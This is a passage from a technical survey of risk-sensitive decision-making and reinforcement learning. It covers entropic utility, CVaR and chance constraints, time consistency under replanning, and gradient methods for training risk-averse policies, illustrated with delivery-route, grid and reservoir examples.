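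However, the complaint conflates two different changes. If the programmer is only converting dollars to cents, β should change from −0.01 per dollar to −0.0001 per cent so that the controller behaves as before, and forgetting to change it is a bug.

If the stakes really are ten times larger, an unchanged β makes the controller more cautious, which may be what its owner wants. Many people would bet $10 on terms they would refuse for $100,000. CVaR cannot express this preference, because at a given α, multiplying all the outcomes by the same positive factor does not change how it ranks gambles.

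### Constraints and worst-case criteria

All of these measures trade risk against reward, whereas a chance constraint, such as the two standard deviations of clearance at the cliff edge, limits the probability of failure. The designer defines the failure and sets the limit, and the planner then maximises the mean among the plans that meet it.

The planner's choice depends on the definition of failure as well as the limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and failure means a return below 0. The short route fails 10% of the time, so the planner rejects it and takes the gamble, which has the next-highest mean. If failure instead means a return below 5, the gamble fails 80% of the time and the planner takes the long route. With a limit of 10%, it takes the short route under either definition.

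A chance constraint amounts to a requirement on value at risk (VaR), which is the return at the edge of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Neither depends on how bad the outcomes beyond that edge are. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers. The first has costs of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the second has costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion with the same probabilities. At the 30% level the VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot minimising VaR picks the second despite its 20% chance of a ten billion cost. They consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events, such as hitting an obstacle, but not when failures vary in severity. They report that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

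A designer can also use CVaR as a constraint. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk-Aware Robotics* that this guarantees the corresponding chance constraint. If a plan's CVaR at level α is at least some threshold, the probability of a return below that threshold is at most α. The converse is false, as the short route shows. It has a 10% chance of a return below 0, which satisfies a 10% limit, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is −20, below the threshold of 0.

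Variance can also be either a penalty or a limit. The lecture slides *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) list both, along with the reverse problem of minimising variance subject to a lower bound on the mean. The planner takes the short route with a variance limit of 100 and the long one with a limit of 50.

A worst-case criterion scores each plan by its worst possible return. Entropic utility approaches this criterion as β goes to minus infinity, and CVaR does so as α goes to zero. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage. Akella and colleagues similarly note that a rescue robot might find no acceptable path through rubble. The criterion makes more sense for narrow tasks with known bounds on the disturbances, such as keeping a machine on a planned track. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so the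 engineer has to decide which disturbances to exclude before a worst case can be defined.

### Choosing a value

One way to choose the parameter is to ask the person who will bear the risk. Suppose an operator says they would accept the short route only if the chance of a collision were below 1%. Setting the two routes' scores equal at that probability gives β = −0.16 for entropic utility, or α = 0.06 for CVaR.

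The two settings give the same answer to that question but not to others. If the penalty for a collision were 200 instead of 20, the CVaR controller would take the short route when the chance of a collision was below about 1 in 700. The entropic controller would take it only below about three in a quadrillion. Few operators would want a threshold that strict, so a designer should ask about stakes of several sizes before choosing a measure and setting its parameter.

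People's answers may not fit any value of β. In a problem Maurice Allais devised in 1953, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both choices offer the same exchange, which is to give up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. People refuse it in the first choice and accept it in the second. No value of β can produce both answers, because ranking plans by entropic utility is the same as ranking them by the mean of a fixed function of the return.

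Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, discuss the Allais problem and find further difficulties with questionnaires. People's hypothetical choices do not predict their actual ones, and different ways of asking about risk give inconsistent results. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the risk measure from how people assess risk in the application itself.

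A designer can also choose among policies instead of values of the risk parameter β. Marthe and colleagues developed an algorithm that finds, to a chosen accuracy, the values of β at which the best policy changes. It returns a finite list of policies, which the designer can compare by a more familiar quantity, such as the probability of a poor return.

They tested this on a simulated shop that holds up to ten items and orders stock over ten periods of random demand. When a poor return was defined as at most a quarter of the best achievable mean, the risk-neutral policy had about a 1.1 in 10,000 chance of a poor return, compared with about 1.3 in 100,000 for the best of the 20 policies on the list. The gain in CVaR at α = 0.05 was much smaller, from 31.5 to 32.5. Policies that also tracked past rewards could reduce the probability of a poor return to about 6 in 10 million, so the list is convenient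 but not optimal for this purpose.

Researchers often choose CVaR because α is easier to explain than β, which is the reason *Return Capping* (2025) gives for using the CVaR of whole runs. The value of α still has to suit the task. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested several values on an agent crossing a windy area beside lava, and varied the wind between training and testing. The choice of α strongly affected how often the agent fell into the lava, and as the wind made the task riskier, the average result across the values moved closer to the worst result.

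*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* recommends entropic value at risk (EVaR), a coherent measure for which the designer chooses a level α and β is then set by optimization. In the notation used here, EVaR is the largest value of U(X) − (log α)/β over all negative β. It is never higher than CVaR at the same level and can be far lower. On the delivery routes, EVaR favours the long route at any α below about 0.98, compared with 0.6 for CVaR. A designer who reused an α from CVaR would therefore get a much more cautious controller.

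### The objection that no value is correct

A critic may say that all these procedures only hide an arbitrary choice. No theorem justifies choosing β = −0.04 over β = −0.03, and the two values lead to different routes.

Some philosophers and economists would say the correct value of β is zero. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a long tradition that defends maximising expected utility as the only rational way to choose. But expected utility is the mean of what the agent ultimately values, which a reward function may not measure. If losing 20 is more than twice as bad for an operator as losing 10, a negative β can correct for this. On this view, β describes how the operator values returns, and a designer can set it wrongly by misjudging the operator's preferences. CVaR cannot be justified this way, because for α below 1 its ranking does not match the mean of any fixed function of the return.

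No single value suits every controller, including β = 0 and α = 1, which give the mean, so a designer who keeps the mean has also made a choice about risk. The choice often needs little precision. The vehicle takes the short route for every β between −0.037 and 0.021, so only an operator whose preferences lie close to one of those limits needs to choose β exactly.

It is harder to say who should set the agent's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish between agents that act as a user's proxy, which should copy the user's attitude, and off-the-shelf tools, whose developers should set or restrict it. The operator's preference may not be enough when other people share the risk. The operator of a delivery vehicle collects the reward for a fast trip, but a pedestrian may suffer much of the harm from a collision. Unless the −20 already includes the pedestrian's losses, a β based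 on the operator's preference will be too high.

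## Risk over many steps and the effect of replanning

The delivery example involves one decision, so the controller applies its risk measure once. Most controllers make many decisions in a run and learn something after each one, so their designers must choose both a risk measure and when to apply it. The timing matters because a controller that reapplies the same measure with the same setting at every step may abandon its own plan.

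### Static and nested measures

A static risk measure scores the total return of a run once, from the start. A nested risk measure works backwards from the last step, scoring the possible outcomes of each step and treating those scores as the outcomes of the step before. Over three random steps, nested CVaR is the CVaR of a CVaR of a CVaR. Many researchers call nested measures "dynamic", although *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that a dynamic risk measure is formally any sequence of one-step measures and need not be nested.

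Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, give the Bellman equation for nested risk. With a reward that depends only on the state and action, it is

V(s) = maxₐ ρ[ R(s, a) + γV(s′) ],

where ρ is the risk measure, applied to the random next state s′. If ρ is the mean, this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, call a policy time-consistent if it is optimal at the start and stays optimal at every later stage, given what has happened so far. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) distinguishes this property of a policy from "dynamic consistency", which means that the preferences themselves do not reverse over time.

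### A plan that the controller abandons

Suppose a run pays 100 with probability 1/2. Otherwise the agent must choose between a guaranteed payoff of 1 and a bet that wins 10 or loses 5 with equal probability. The agent maximises CVaR at α = 0.5.

| When the agent plans | CVaR if it bets | CVaR if it takes the sure 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.5 | 1 | Bet |
| On reaching the choice | −5 | 1 | Sure 1 |

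At the start, the worst half of the outcomes is the runs that miss the 100. Betting returns 2.5 on average in those runs, which is more than the sure 1, so the agent plans to bet. If it reaches the choice and replans with α = 0.5, the worst half of the bet's outcomes is the loss of 5, so it takes the sure 1 instead.

CVaR now takes the worst half of a smaller set of outcomes, even though the agent has learned nothing new about the bet and its model was correct all along. The worst half included both results of the bet when calculated from the start, but it includes only the loss when calculated at the choice.

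Replanning here leaves the agent worse off by its own standard. Measured from the start, it lowers the agent's CVaR from 2.5 to 1 and its mean return from 51.25 to 50.5.

Any controller that replans at every step with a fixed α can make this mistake, including MPC. According to *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011), practitioners commonly apply a static measure to all remaining costs at each stage. Some learning algorithms do much the same when they estimate each action's return distribution and take the action with the best CVaR. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that such methods learn a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested risk. Setting α = 0.05 in one of these controllers therefore doesn't guarantee that it maximises the average return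 of the worst 5% of runs.

### Why entropic utility keeps to its plan

Undiscounted entropic utility does not have this problem. Let G be the return from the next step onwards. After action a in state s, the total is R(s, a) + G, and the exponential splits it into two factors:

E[exp(β(R(s, a) + G))] = exp(βR(s, a)) × E[exp(βG)].

Let V(s′) be the best entropic utility available from the next state s′. Under the policy that achieves it, the average of exp(βG) over runs from s′ is exp(βV(s′)). Averaging over the possible next states, taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives

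V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ T(s′ | s, a) exp(βV(s′)) ].

Raising any V(s′) never lowers the right-hand side, whether β is positive or negative. The best policy from s′ is therefore also the best continuation of a plan that starts at s, so replanning at s′ gives no reason to change the plan. The equation also has the nested form, with entropic utility as ρ, so static and nested risk are the same in this case.

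In the example, the 100 adds the same term, ½ exp(100β), to the average for both plans, so it doesn't affect which is better. At β = −0.1, the bet scores −0.1 when evaluated at the choice, so the agent takes the sure 1. Taking the sure 1 is also better when evaluated from the start, with a score of 7.9 compared with 6.8 for betting. The agent switches to betting above about β = −0.055, whether it evaluates the plans from the start or at the choice.

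Few other risk measures can be computed by applying a measure of the same kind at each step. Shapiro and Li note that, among coherent measures that depend only on the return distribution, only the mean and the worst case can. *Beyond CVaR* cites a broader result by Kupper and Schachermayer that if coherence is relaxed to convexity, only the entropic family qualifies. This family includes the mean and the worst case as its limits.

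Entropic utility prevents only preference reversals. An MPC controller may still change its plan after observing a gust of wind or because its short horizon has moved forward.

### Discounting makes β shrink

With a discount factor γ, the return from the next step enters the total as γG, and the exponential contains βγG. The planner therefore evaluates G as if the risk parameter were βγ. After t steps, the effective parameter is βγᵗ. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, write the best score as a function of both the state and the parameter:

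V(s, β) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ T(s′ | s, a) exp(βγV(s′, βγ)) ].

With γ = 0.99, the effective β halves about every 69 steps. A setting of −0.05 has shrunk to about −0.0025 after 300 steps.

The best action in a given state can therefore depend on when the controller reaches it. Bäuerle and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy stops changing after a finite number of steps. From then on, a risk-neutral planner could also choose that policy. This is a serious drawback for a machine that runs indefinitely, because its designer may have wanted the same caution at every step.

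Discounting also brings back the problem with replanning. Suppose β = −0.05 and γ = 0.99 for the delivery vehicle. If it has to choose a route immediately, it takes the long one. If the choice comes 31 or more steps later, the original plan is to take the short route, because the effective β will have risen above −0.037 by then. But a controller that restarts the calculation at every step uses the full −0.05 when it reaches the choice, so it takes the long route.

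The designer can prevent this by not resetting the time step when the controller replans, so that β continues to shrink as planned. If the task has limited length, the designer can instead drop the discount. The designer can also use the nested equation with β fixed at every step. The controller's caution then doesn't fade, but it no longer optimizes the entropic utility of the discounted return.

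### Remembering the return so far

A controller can follow a static CVaR plan if it tracks its progress. The alternative formula for CVaR in the previous section uses a cut-off η and penalises the average shortfall below it. Once the planner has fixed η, it only has to minimise that shortfall.

In the example, η = 10 is an optimal cut-off from the start. When the agent reaches the choice, taking the sure 1 leaves a shortfall of 9. The bet leaves a shortfall of either 0 or 15, which averages 7.5, so the agent bets as planned. If it had already collected 4, it would need only 6 more to reach the cut-off. The agent can therefore choose its actions using only its current state and the distance left to the cut-off.

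Bäuerle and Ott introduced this method in 2011. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* calls the extra number "stock". The stock starts at −η, and at each step the program adds the reward and divides by γ, which keeps the stock on the same scale as later rewards. The planner finds a policy for every combination of state and stock, then searches a grid of starting stocks for the one that gives the highest CVaR.

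The planner stores a return distribution for each combination of state and stock, instead of one value for each state, and picks the action whose distribution scores best. Including the stock lets this approach optimise the mean of any function of the return in undiscounted tasks of limited length, whereas without it the approach can optimise only the mean and exponential utilities.

The researchers tested a neural-network version on 4-by-4 grids. In one grid, a safe exit gave a reward of 1 and a risky exit gave 3, but the cells next to the risky exit gave −2 half the time. They trained the agent 30 times and ran each trained agent at several values of α. At low α the agent went to the safe exit, and it reached the risky one more often as α rose. This was a mild test, because a route through one penalty cell returned about 3 or about 1, so its worst result was about as good as the safe exit.

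In some runs the agent collected nothing, which is a poor result at any α. The researchers attribute this to estimation errors that made every action look equally good, so the agent moved at random. Meanwhile, repeated division by γ increased the distance to the cut-off until it exceeded any future reward the agent could collect.

They also trained a risk-seeking agent, which maximised the average of its best returns. The riskiest path had three cells that each gave a reward of 1.5 half the time, while the safest paths guaranteed about 3 in total. When set to consider only the best 1% of returns, the agent received the maximum of about 4.5 in roughly one run in eight. It received nothing in only about 3% of runs, compared with 12.5% for an agent that never left the riskiest path. After a first zero, the maximum was out of reach and every action scored the same. The stock therefore changed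 the agent's behaviour during the run only by leaving it with no preference between actions, so it chose at random and often moved onto cells with a guaranteed reward.

Later work has made the method easier to use. In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the agent receives its entire score at the end of the run, so a learning algorithm has little guidance before then. Muni and colleagues prove that when the usual updates are applied to bounded value functions, the only solution is zero everywhere. They instead reward the agent at each step for reducing its shortfall. With a cut-off of 10, the sure 1 earns a reward of 1 and the bet earns 10 or −5, but the payment of 100 earns only 10 because returns above the cut-off do not count. A single training run covers a grid of starting stocks, and so every value of α, with an error that depends on how fine the grid is.

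Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, apply the same idea to a wider class of static measures. They prove that the best policy needs no random choices and depends on the past only through the accumulated cost. Their general bound on the number of samples needed to find a good policy grows with the fourth power of the number of steps and with the square of how steeply the measure penalises extra cost. For CVaR the steepness is 1/α, so halving α quadruples the bound.

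A controller could also adjust α instead of tracking its return. In the example, α would rise from 0.5 to 1 at the choice, because that whole branch lies in the worst half of the original outcomes. At α = 1, the agent bets. However, according to Muni and colleagues, later researchers showed that a widely used 2015 planning method based on this idea can miss the best policy. Chávez and Li add that the method's equations are valid only for evaluating an already chosen policy.

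### Nested measures and growing caution

Nested CVaR avoids reversals because each step's score takes later choices into account. In the example, the agent will take the sure 1, so the whole run gets a score of 1 from the start. Rigter notes the practical advantage that the best policy depends only on the current state, so the controller does not need a stock.

The disadvantage of nested CVaR is that its caution accumulates over steps. Suppose a machine can make ten independent attempts at a task, each of which returns +2 or −1 with equal probability. The mean total is 5, and the static CVaR at α = 0.5 is about 1.3, so a controller using either measure would choose the attempts over a guaranteed 0. Under nested CVaR, each attempt scores −1 and the series scores −10, which is the total if all ten attempts fail, an outcome with probability 1 in 1,024. Each further attempt lowers the nested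 score by 1, although it raises the mean by 0.5.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives a more extreme example. An agent using nested CVaR at α = 0.1 accepted a certain loss of 4 to avoid a possible loss of 5. The alternative gave a reward of 2 with probability 0.9, and the probability of losing 5 was at most 1 in 10,000. The loss of 5 could occur only after a series of one-in-ten events, and nested CVaR counted only the worst tenth of outcomes at each one.

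They also compared three controllers on a grid at α = 0.18. The agent started at the top left and could move left or right. Either move could push it down a row, but a move right was twice as likely to do so as a move left. The reward was +3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left, and −15 for falling off the bottom.

The nested controller headed left from the start. The controller that replanned with a fixed α headed for the goal but turned back if it slipped into a lower row. The controller that committed to its original plan kept going right even in the bottom row, where an agent starting there with α = 0.18 would have headed left. At much higher or lower values of α, the three behaved more alike. Gagne and Dayan based the committed controller on the flawed 2015 method, so its policy may not be exactly optimal, but the contrast between the other two controllers does not depend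 on that method.

Raising α at each step reduces the accumulated caution, but the designer must then choose a value that suits the number of random steps. Luo and Delage made nested CVaR easier to learn without a model of the environment. Their algorithm learns from individual transitions and estimates the value at risk faster than the CVaR. It learned cautious policies in test problems where some other methods failed. However, a low nested score can still reflect a very unlikely sequence of events.

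### Whether to require time consistency

The case for time consistency is that a plan is of little use if the controller will not carry it out. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) calls time consistency the most basic requirement for long-run planning. An inconsistent plan can also mislead people who rely on its forecast. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (2021), an option seller uses static CVaR to plan two rounds of trades that limit possible losses, and underestimates the capital needed by 6%.

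Nested risk measures are time-consistent, but they may measure the wrong thing. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making* (Delage, 2025) lists ease of interpretation as the advantage of static measures and difficulty of interpretation as the drawback of nested ones. An operator can understand "the average of the worst 5% of days", but a CVaR nested a thousand times has no such plain meaning.

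Time consistency is also a weak requirement on its own, because it depends on which measures the controller uses at later stages. Shapiro and Li show that for any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, one can construct later measures that make that policy time-consistent. Because these measures depend on the policy itself, a designer can use them to justify almost any plan after the fact, and so still has to decide whether they are reasonable.

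People often find it hard to keep to an earlier plan, but a machine can do so by storing its cut-off and its return so far. If the operator cares about the distribution of returns over whole runs, a static measure with this memory is a better choice than replanning with a fixed α. This applies, for example, to a company that runs a thousand vehicles and wants to improve its worst days.

Commitment is harder to defend when other people bear the risk. In the example, the committed agent chooses as if it were risk-neutral because its run is already in the worst half. A delivery vehicle that followed the same rule could take more chances late on a bad day than on a good one. That might improve the company's worst days, but a pedestrian has no reason to accept more danger because the vehicle lost time that morning.

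## Optimising a policy on sampled outcomes

A risk measure only scores a plan. To improve the plan, a program needs to know how the score would change if each action changed slightly. These rates of change form the gradient, and most current methods improve a policy by taking many small steps along it.

Randomness makes the gradient harder to compute. When a simulator samples the next state, the action affects only the probabilities, so no formula gives how the sampled state would have changed under a different action. If an engineer can write the model as a formula that takes the noise as an input, the program can differentiate each simulated run directly. Otherwise, it has to estimate the gradient by comparing runs with good and bad outcomes.

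### Differentiating through the noise

The RAPTOR planner of Patton and colleagues differentiates each run directly. It improves a sequence of actions as follows:

1. Draw the noise for every step of m runs in advance.
2. Write each next state as s′ = φ(s, a, ξ), where ξ is the noise and φ is a differentiable function. For the vehicle in its lane, φ is x + u + w.
3. Simulate the m runs with the same actions but different noise, and add up the rewards in each.
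4. Compute the mean and variance of the m returns, and score the plan as the mean plus β/2 times the variance.
5. Use the chain rule to work backwards from the score, through the rewards and states, to each action. Then move each action a little in the direction that raises the score.

The program repeats this hundreds of times. Step 2 is known as the reparameterisation trick. Once the program has fixed the noise, each run is a deterministic function of the actions, and standard machine-learning software can differentiate it. The outcomes still vary because the m runs have different noise.

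In one update of the steering example, the vehicle is at x = 3, the current correction is u = −1.5, and the program has drawn two gusts, +1 and −1. The return is −8.5 in the bad run, where the +1 gust pushes the vehicle outwards, and −2.5 in the good run. Raising u weakens the correction, and the derivative of the return with respect to u is −2 in the bad run and +2 in the good run.

In an extended version of the work, Patton, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributional Framework for Risk-Sensitive End-to-End Planning in Continuous MDPs*, point out that a risk measure amounts to a set of weights on the gradients of the individual runs. For the two gusts, the weights are:

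| Objective | Weight on bad run | Weight on good run | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean-variance, β = −0.25 | 0.875 | 0.125 | −1.5 |
| Entropic utility, β = −0.25 | 0.82 | 0.18 | −1.27 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The risk-neutral planner is already at its best correction, so its gradient is zero. The other three gradients are negative, so those planners correct more strongly. With many normally distributed gusts, the mean-variance planner would settle at u = −1.8. The exact entropic answer is −2, so the mean-variance approximation is off by 0.2.

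For mean-variance, the weight on a run with return R is proportional to 1 + β(R − mean). When β is negative, this weight is negative for returns more than 1/|β| above the mean, which is where mean-variance stops being monotone. The program then changes the actions to lower the returns of these good runs.

### Open-loop plans and closed-loop policies

RAPTOR can produce an open-loop plan by adjusting the actions directly, or a closed-loop policy by adjusting the weights of a neural network that chooses each action from the current state. With a policy, the chain rule has more terms because each action depends on the state, which depends on earlier actions.

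Patton and colleagues prove that the entropic utility of the best open-loop plan is a lower bound on that of the best closed-loop policy. Their proof starts with a policy that chooses each action after observing the noise so far, then moves the choices to the start one at a time until the policy becomes an open-loop plan. Entropic utility is monotone, so the information lost in each move can lower it but never raise it.

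For example, suppose a gust moves a vehicle one metre left or right of its lane centre with equal probability. The controller can then steer by up to a metre, and loses 1 for each metre it ends up from the centre. A closed-loop policy steers back and always returns 0. An open-loop plan that steers straight always returns −1. An open-loop plan that steers a metre left returns 0 or −2, which has the same mean but is worse for a risk-averse controller. The best open-loop plan for a risk-averse controller therefore returns −1, compared with 0 for the closed-loop policy.

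The bound compares the best plan with the best policy, but training may not find either. In the 2022 experiments, policies sometimes did worse than plans. Patton and colleagues attribute this to the network's extra parameters and the requirement that it work across the whole state space.

### Navigation, reservoirs and heating

Both versions of the work used three simulated tasks. In the first, a vehicle crosses a plane towards a goal and loses reward at each step in proportion to its distance from the goal. A box on the direct path adds noise to the vehicle's position, and the noise grows with the distance travelled inside the box. In the second, the controller releases water between five linked reservoirs under random rainfall, with penalties for levels outside a safe range and heavier ones for overflow. In the third, the controller heats five rooms while the outdoor temperature, the airflow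 and the heat exchange between rooms vary at random. It incurs penalties for heating and for deviations from a target temperature, plus a fixed penalty when a room gets too cold.

The 2021 version compared RAPTOR's plans and policies with risk-neutral ones, using these settings:

| Task | Steps per run | Runs per update | β for RAPTOR | Test runs per controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 20 | 8,192 | −1000 | 10,000 |
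| Reservoirs | 50 | 1,024 | −100 | 250,000 |
| Heating | 125 | 128 | −40 | 10,000 |

Training took less than three minutes for each controller on a computer with a consumer graphics card.

In the navigation task, the risk-neutral plan had the lowest mean return and often missed the goal because it entered the noisy box and could not correct its course. The risk-neutral policy also crossed the box but steered back towards the goal, and it had the highest mean return. Both RAPTOR controllers went around the box and had a lower mean return than the risk-neutral policy, but a much narrower spread.

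In the reservoir task, RAPTOR's plan kept water levels lower than the risk-neutral plan did, so overflows were less likely. The risk-neutral policy had a smaller variance than RAPTOR's plan, which suggests that reacting to the rain reduced risk more than a risk-averse objective did. RAPTOR's policy combined the two and had the smallest variance. In the heating task, RAPTOR's policy kept the rooms warm enough to avoid the cold penalty in every run, while the risk-neutral controllers heated less and often incurred it.

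Patton and colleagues chose β for the plans by making it more negative until the variance fell significantly, so the plans' lower variance is partly a result of how they chose β. They reused the same β for the policies, which are therefore a fairer test. The β values are also extreme. At β = −1000 the score is the mean minus 500 times the variance, so the navigation planner was close to minimising variance alone. It no longer approximated entropic utility, which at that β would be almost a worst-case criterion.

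They also tried the exact entropic utility, but overflow limited them to β = −0.001 for navigation and reservoirs and −0.0001 for heating. The variance fell much less than in the main experiments.

The reservoir and heating results are suspiciously good, because RAPTOR had both a higher mean return and a lower variance than the risk-neutral controllers. A risk-neutral planner maximises the mean, so if it had worked properly, no cautious planner of the same kind could have beaten it on the mean. Patton and colleagues explain that large penalties apply only outside the safe bounds, so staying well inside those bounds also raises the mean. This explains why caution sacrifices little mean return in these tasks, but not why the risk-neutral planner missed the better solution.

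The shape of the penalty may explain the result in the heating task. The cold penalty is a fixed amount that applies as soon as the temperature drops to a threshold. It is flat on both sides of that threshold, so unless the program smoothed it, it added nothing to the gradient of the mean, which the risk-neutral planner follows. It did affect RAPTOR's weights, because runs with a penalty fall far below the mean and get more weight. The rooms in those runs are too cold, so RAPTOR could learn to avoid the penalty by adding heat.

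For the 2022 version, Patton and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method and added CVaR. More cautious plans generally had a smaller spread of returns, and the risk-neutral plan often had the higher mean, as theory predicts. In navigation, however, CVaR plans had both a higher mean and a lower variance. The researchers suspect that the risk-neutral planner's volatile returns made it hard to decide when to stop training.

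The three tasks show that sampling runs and weighting their gradients quickly produces the intended behaviour, at least when the model is known and smooth. They don't reliably show how much performance is lost by being cautious, because some of the risk-neutral baselines didn't reach their own optimum.

### When the model has no usable derivative

Many simulators are not smooth. For example, a robot's foot either touches the ground or does not, and a delivery vehicle cannot take a mixture of two routes. An engineer may also have only data from recorded runs, with no formula for the dynamics. A program can still estimate a gradient if the policy chooses actions at random, with probabilities π(a | s) that depend on adjustable weights θ. Changing θ then changes the probability of each run but not its return.

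For entropic utility, this gives

∇U = (1/β) × E[exp(βX) × Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)] / E[exp(βX)],

where X is the return of a run and the sum covers its steps. The term ∇log π is the direction in which to change θ to make an action more likely. The model's transition probabilities drop out because they do not depend on θ. This is called a score-function gradient. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, credit its use with entropic utility to a 2019 paper by Nass, Belousov and Peters.

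The average of the summed ∇log π terms is zero, so subtracting a constant from the factor that multiplies them does not change the expected gradient. With a suitable constant, the factor for each run becomes

[exp(β(X − U)) − 1] / β.

A run's actions become more likely if the factor is positive and less likely if it is negative. As β approaches zero, the factor becomes X minus the mean return, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

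Suppose a policy picks each of the three delivery routes a third of the time. Its mean return is 6, and at β = −0.1 its entropic utility is 1.9. The factors are:

| Run | Return | Factor at β = 0 | Factor at β = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, safe | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Short, collision | −20 | −26 | −79.2 |
| Long | 5 | −1 | 2.7 |
| Gamble, win | 30 | 24 | 9.4 |
| Gamble, no win | 0 | −6 | −2.1 |

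At β = 0, the factors averaged over each route's outcomes are +1 for the short route, −1 for the long route and 0 for the gamble, so the policy shifts towards the short route. At β = −0.1, the averages are −2.9, +2.7 and +0.2 respectively, so the policy shifts towards the long route.

The table also shows why this estimator is noisy. At β = −0.1, nine out of ten short trips make the short route more likely, and the correct update depends on a rare collision with a factor of −79. About 36% of batches of 30 runs contain no collision, and in those batches the short route looks like the best of the three. Differentiating through the noise still requires sampling rare events, but it shows how each action affected the return of its run. The score-function method uses only the total return, so it adjusts the probability of every action in the run according to that total.

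### Why CVaR wastes samples

The corresponding estimate for CVaR uses only the worst runs. From N runs, the program finds the return q at the edge of the worst fraction α, and estimates the gradient as

∇CVaR ≈ 1/(αN) × Σ (R − q) × Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where the outer sum covers only the runs with a return R of at most q. At α = 0.05, a batch of 1,000 runs supplies about 50 that count. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, describe two further problems. The program learns nothing from its successes, which earlier researchers called "blindness to success". And if the worst returns are all equal, every R − q is zero and so is the gradient.

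The delivery routes show both problems. When the policy picks each route a third of the time and α = 0.1, the edge of the worst tenth is a return of 0. Only collisions fall below it, so one run in 30 determines the whole update, which is enough to steer the policy away from the short route. Suppose the policy then chooses equally between the long route and the gamble. 40% of its runs return 0, so the worst tenth consists entirely of zeros and the gradient vanishes. The policy stops improving at a CVaR of 0, even though half of its runs take the long route and always taking it would give a CVaR of 5. When the policy chooses only between these two routes, training stalls whenever it picks the gamble at least 12.5% of the time.

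Researchers have tried several repairs, which Luo and Delage review:

- Greenberg and colleagues (2022) sampled dangerous conditions more often. This requires some control over the randomness, which a simulator may allow but the real world does not.
- A 2024 method mixes a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one. It works mainly when the cautious and risk-neutral actions are the same in most states.
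- Kim and Min (2024) trained a predictor of whether a run will end among the worst, and weighted each reward by that probability.
- *Return Capping* replaces every return above a cap with the cap itself, then maximises the ordinary mean. The cap is the return at the edge of the worst fraction α under the best policy.

Capping returns at 5 fixes the stalled example. The mean capped returns are 2.5 for the short route, 5 for the long route and 1 for the gamble, so every run on the long route now counts in its favour. But the right cap depends on the best policy, which the program has not found yet.

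Luo and Delage's own method relies on the fact that CVaR at level α is the average of the values at risk, or quantiles, at all levels from 0 to α. They maximise

(1 − ω) × CVaR + ω × (average quantile over levels from 0 to α),

with ω between 0 and 1. The two terms are equal for any given policy, so ω does not change the goal. It changes how the program estimates the gradient, because the best achievable quantiles satisfy a Bellman-style equation that a program can learn from every step of every run.

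In its simplest form, the learning rule raises the estimate of the α-quantile by an amount proportional to α when an outcome is above the estimate, and lowers it by an amount proportional to 1 − α when the outcome is below. Suppose the estimate at α = 0.1 is slightly above 0 in the stalled example. A run on the long route always raises it by 0.1 units. A run on the gamble raises it by 0.1 one time in five and lowers it by 0.9 otherwise, for an average change of −0.7. The program updates the policy using these averages, so successful runs now contribute to the update and the policy shifts towards the long route.

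Luo and Delage report that, in tasks where they could verify cautious behaviour, their method improved substantially on the plain CVaR gradient and consistently beat other existing methods. They train policies that depend only on the current state. The best policy for static CVaR generally also needs a record of past rewards, like the stock in the previous section, so improving the samples may not be enough to find it.

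### Actor-critic methods and exponentials

A score-function update requires a complete run. Actor-critic methods avoid this by training two networks together. The critic estimates the value of taking an action in a state, and the actor, which is the policy, shifts towards actions with high estimated values. Both can learn from single steps, including old ones stored in memory.

For entropic utility, the natural critic would learn from the Bellman equation in the previous section, but that equation takes the logarithm of an average over next states. A program that sees one next state at a time would average the logarithms instead, which gives a different answer. Researchers have therefore trained critics on the exponential of the value, Z = exp(βQ), where Q is the entropic utility of the return still to come. It satisfies

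Z(s, a) = exp(βR(s, a)) × E[Z(s′)],

where Z(s′) is the value of Z in the next state under the policy's next action. There is no logarithm, so single samples suffice.

The drawback is that the numbers can become too large or too small. The 32-bit format common in neural networks cannot hold numbers above about exp(88), so a return of 100 overflows it at β = 1. At β = −1, the same return gives a number too small for the network to learn from.

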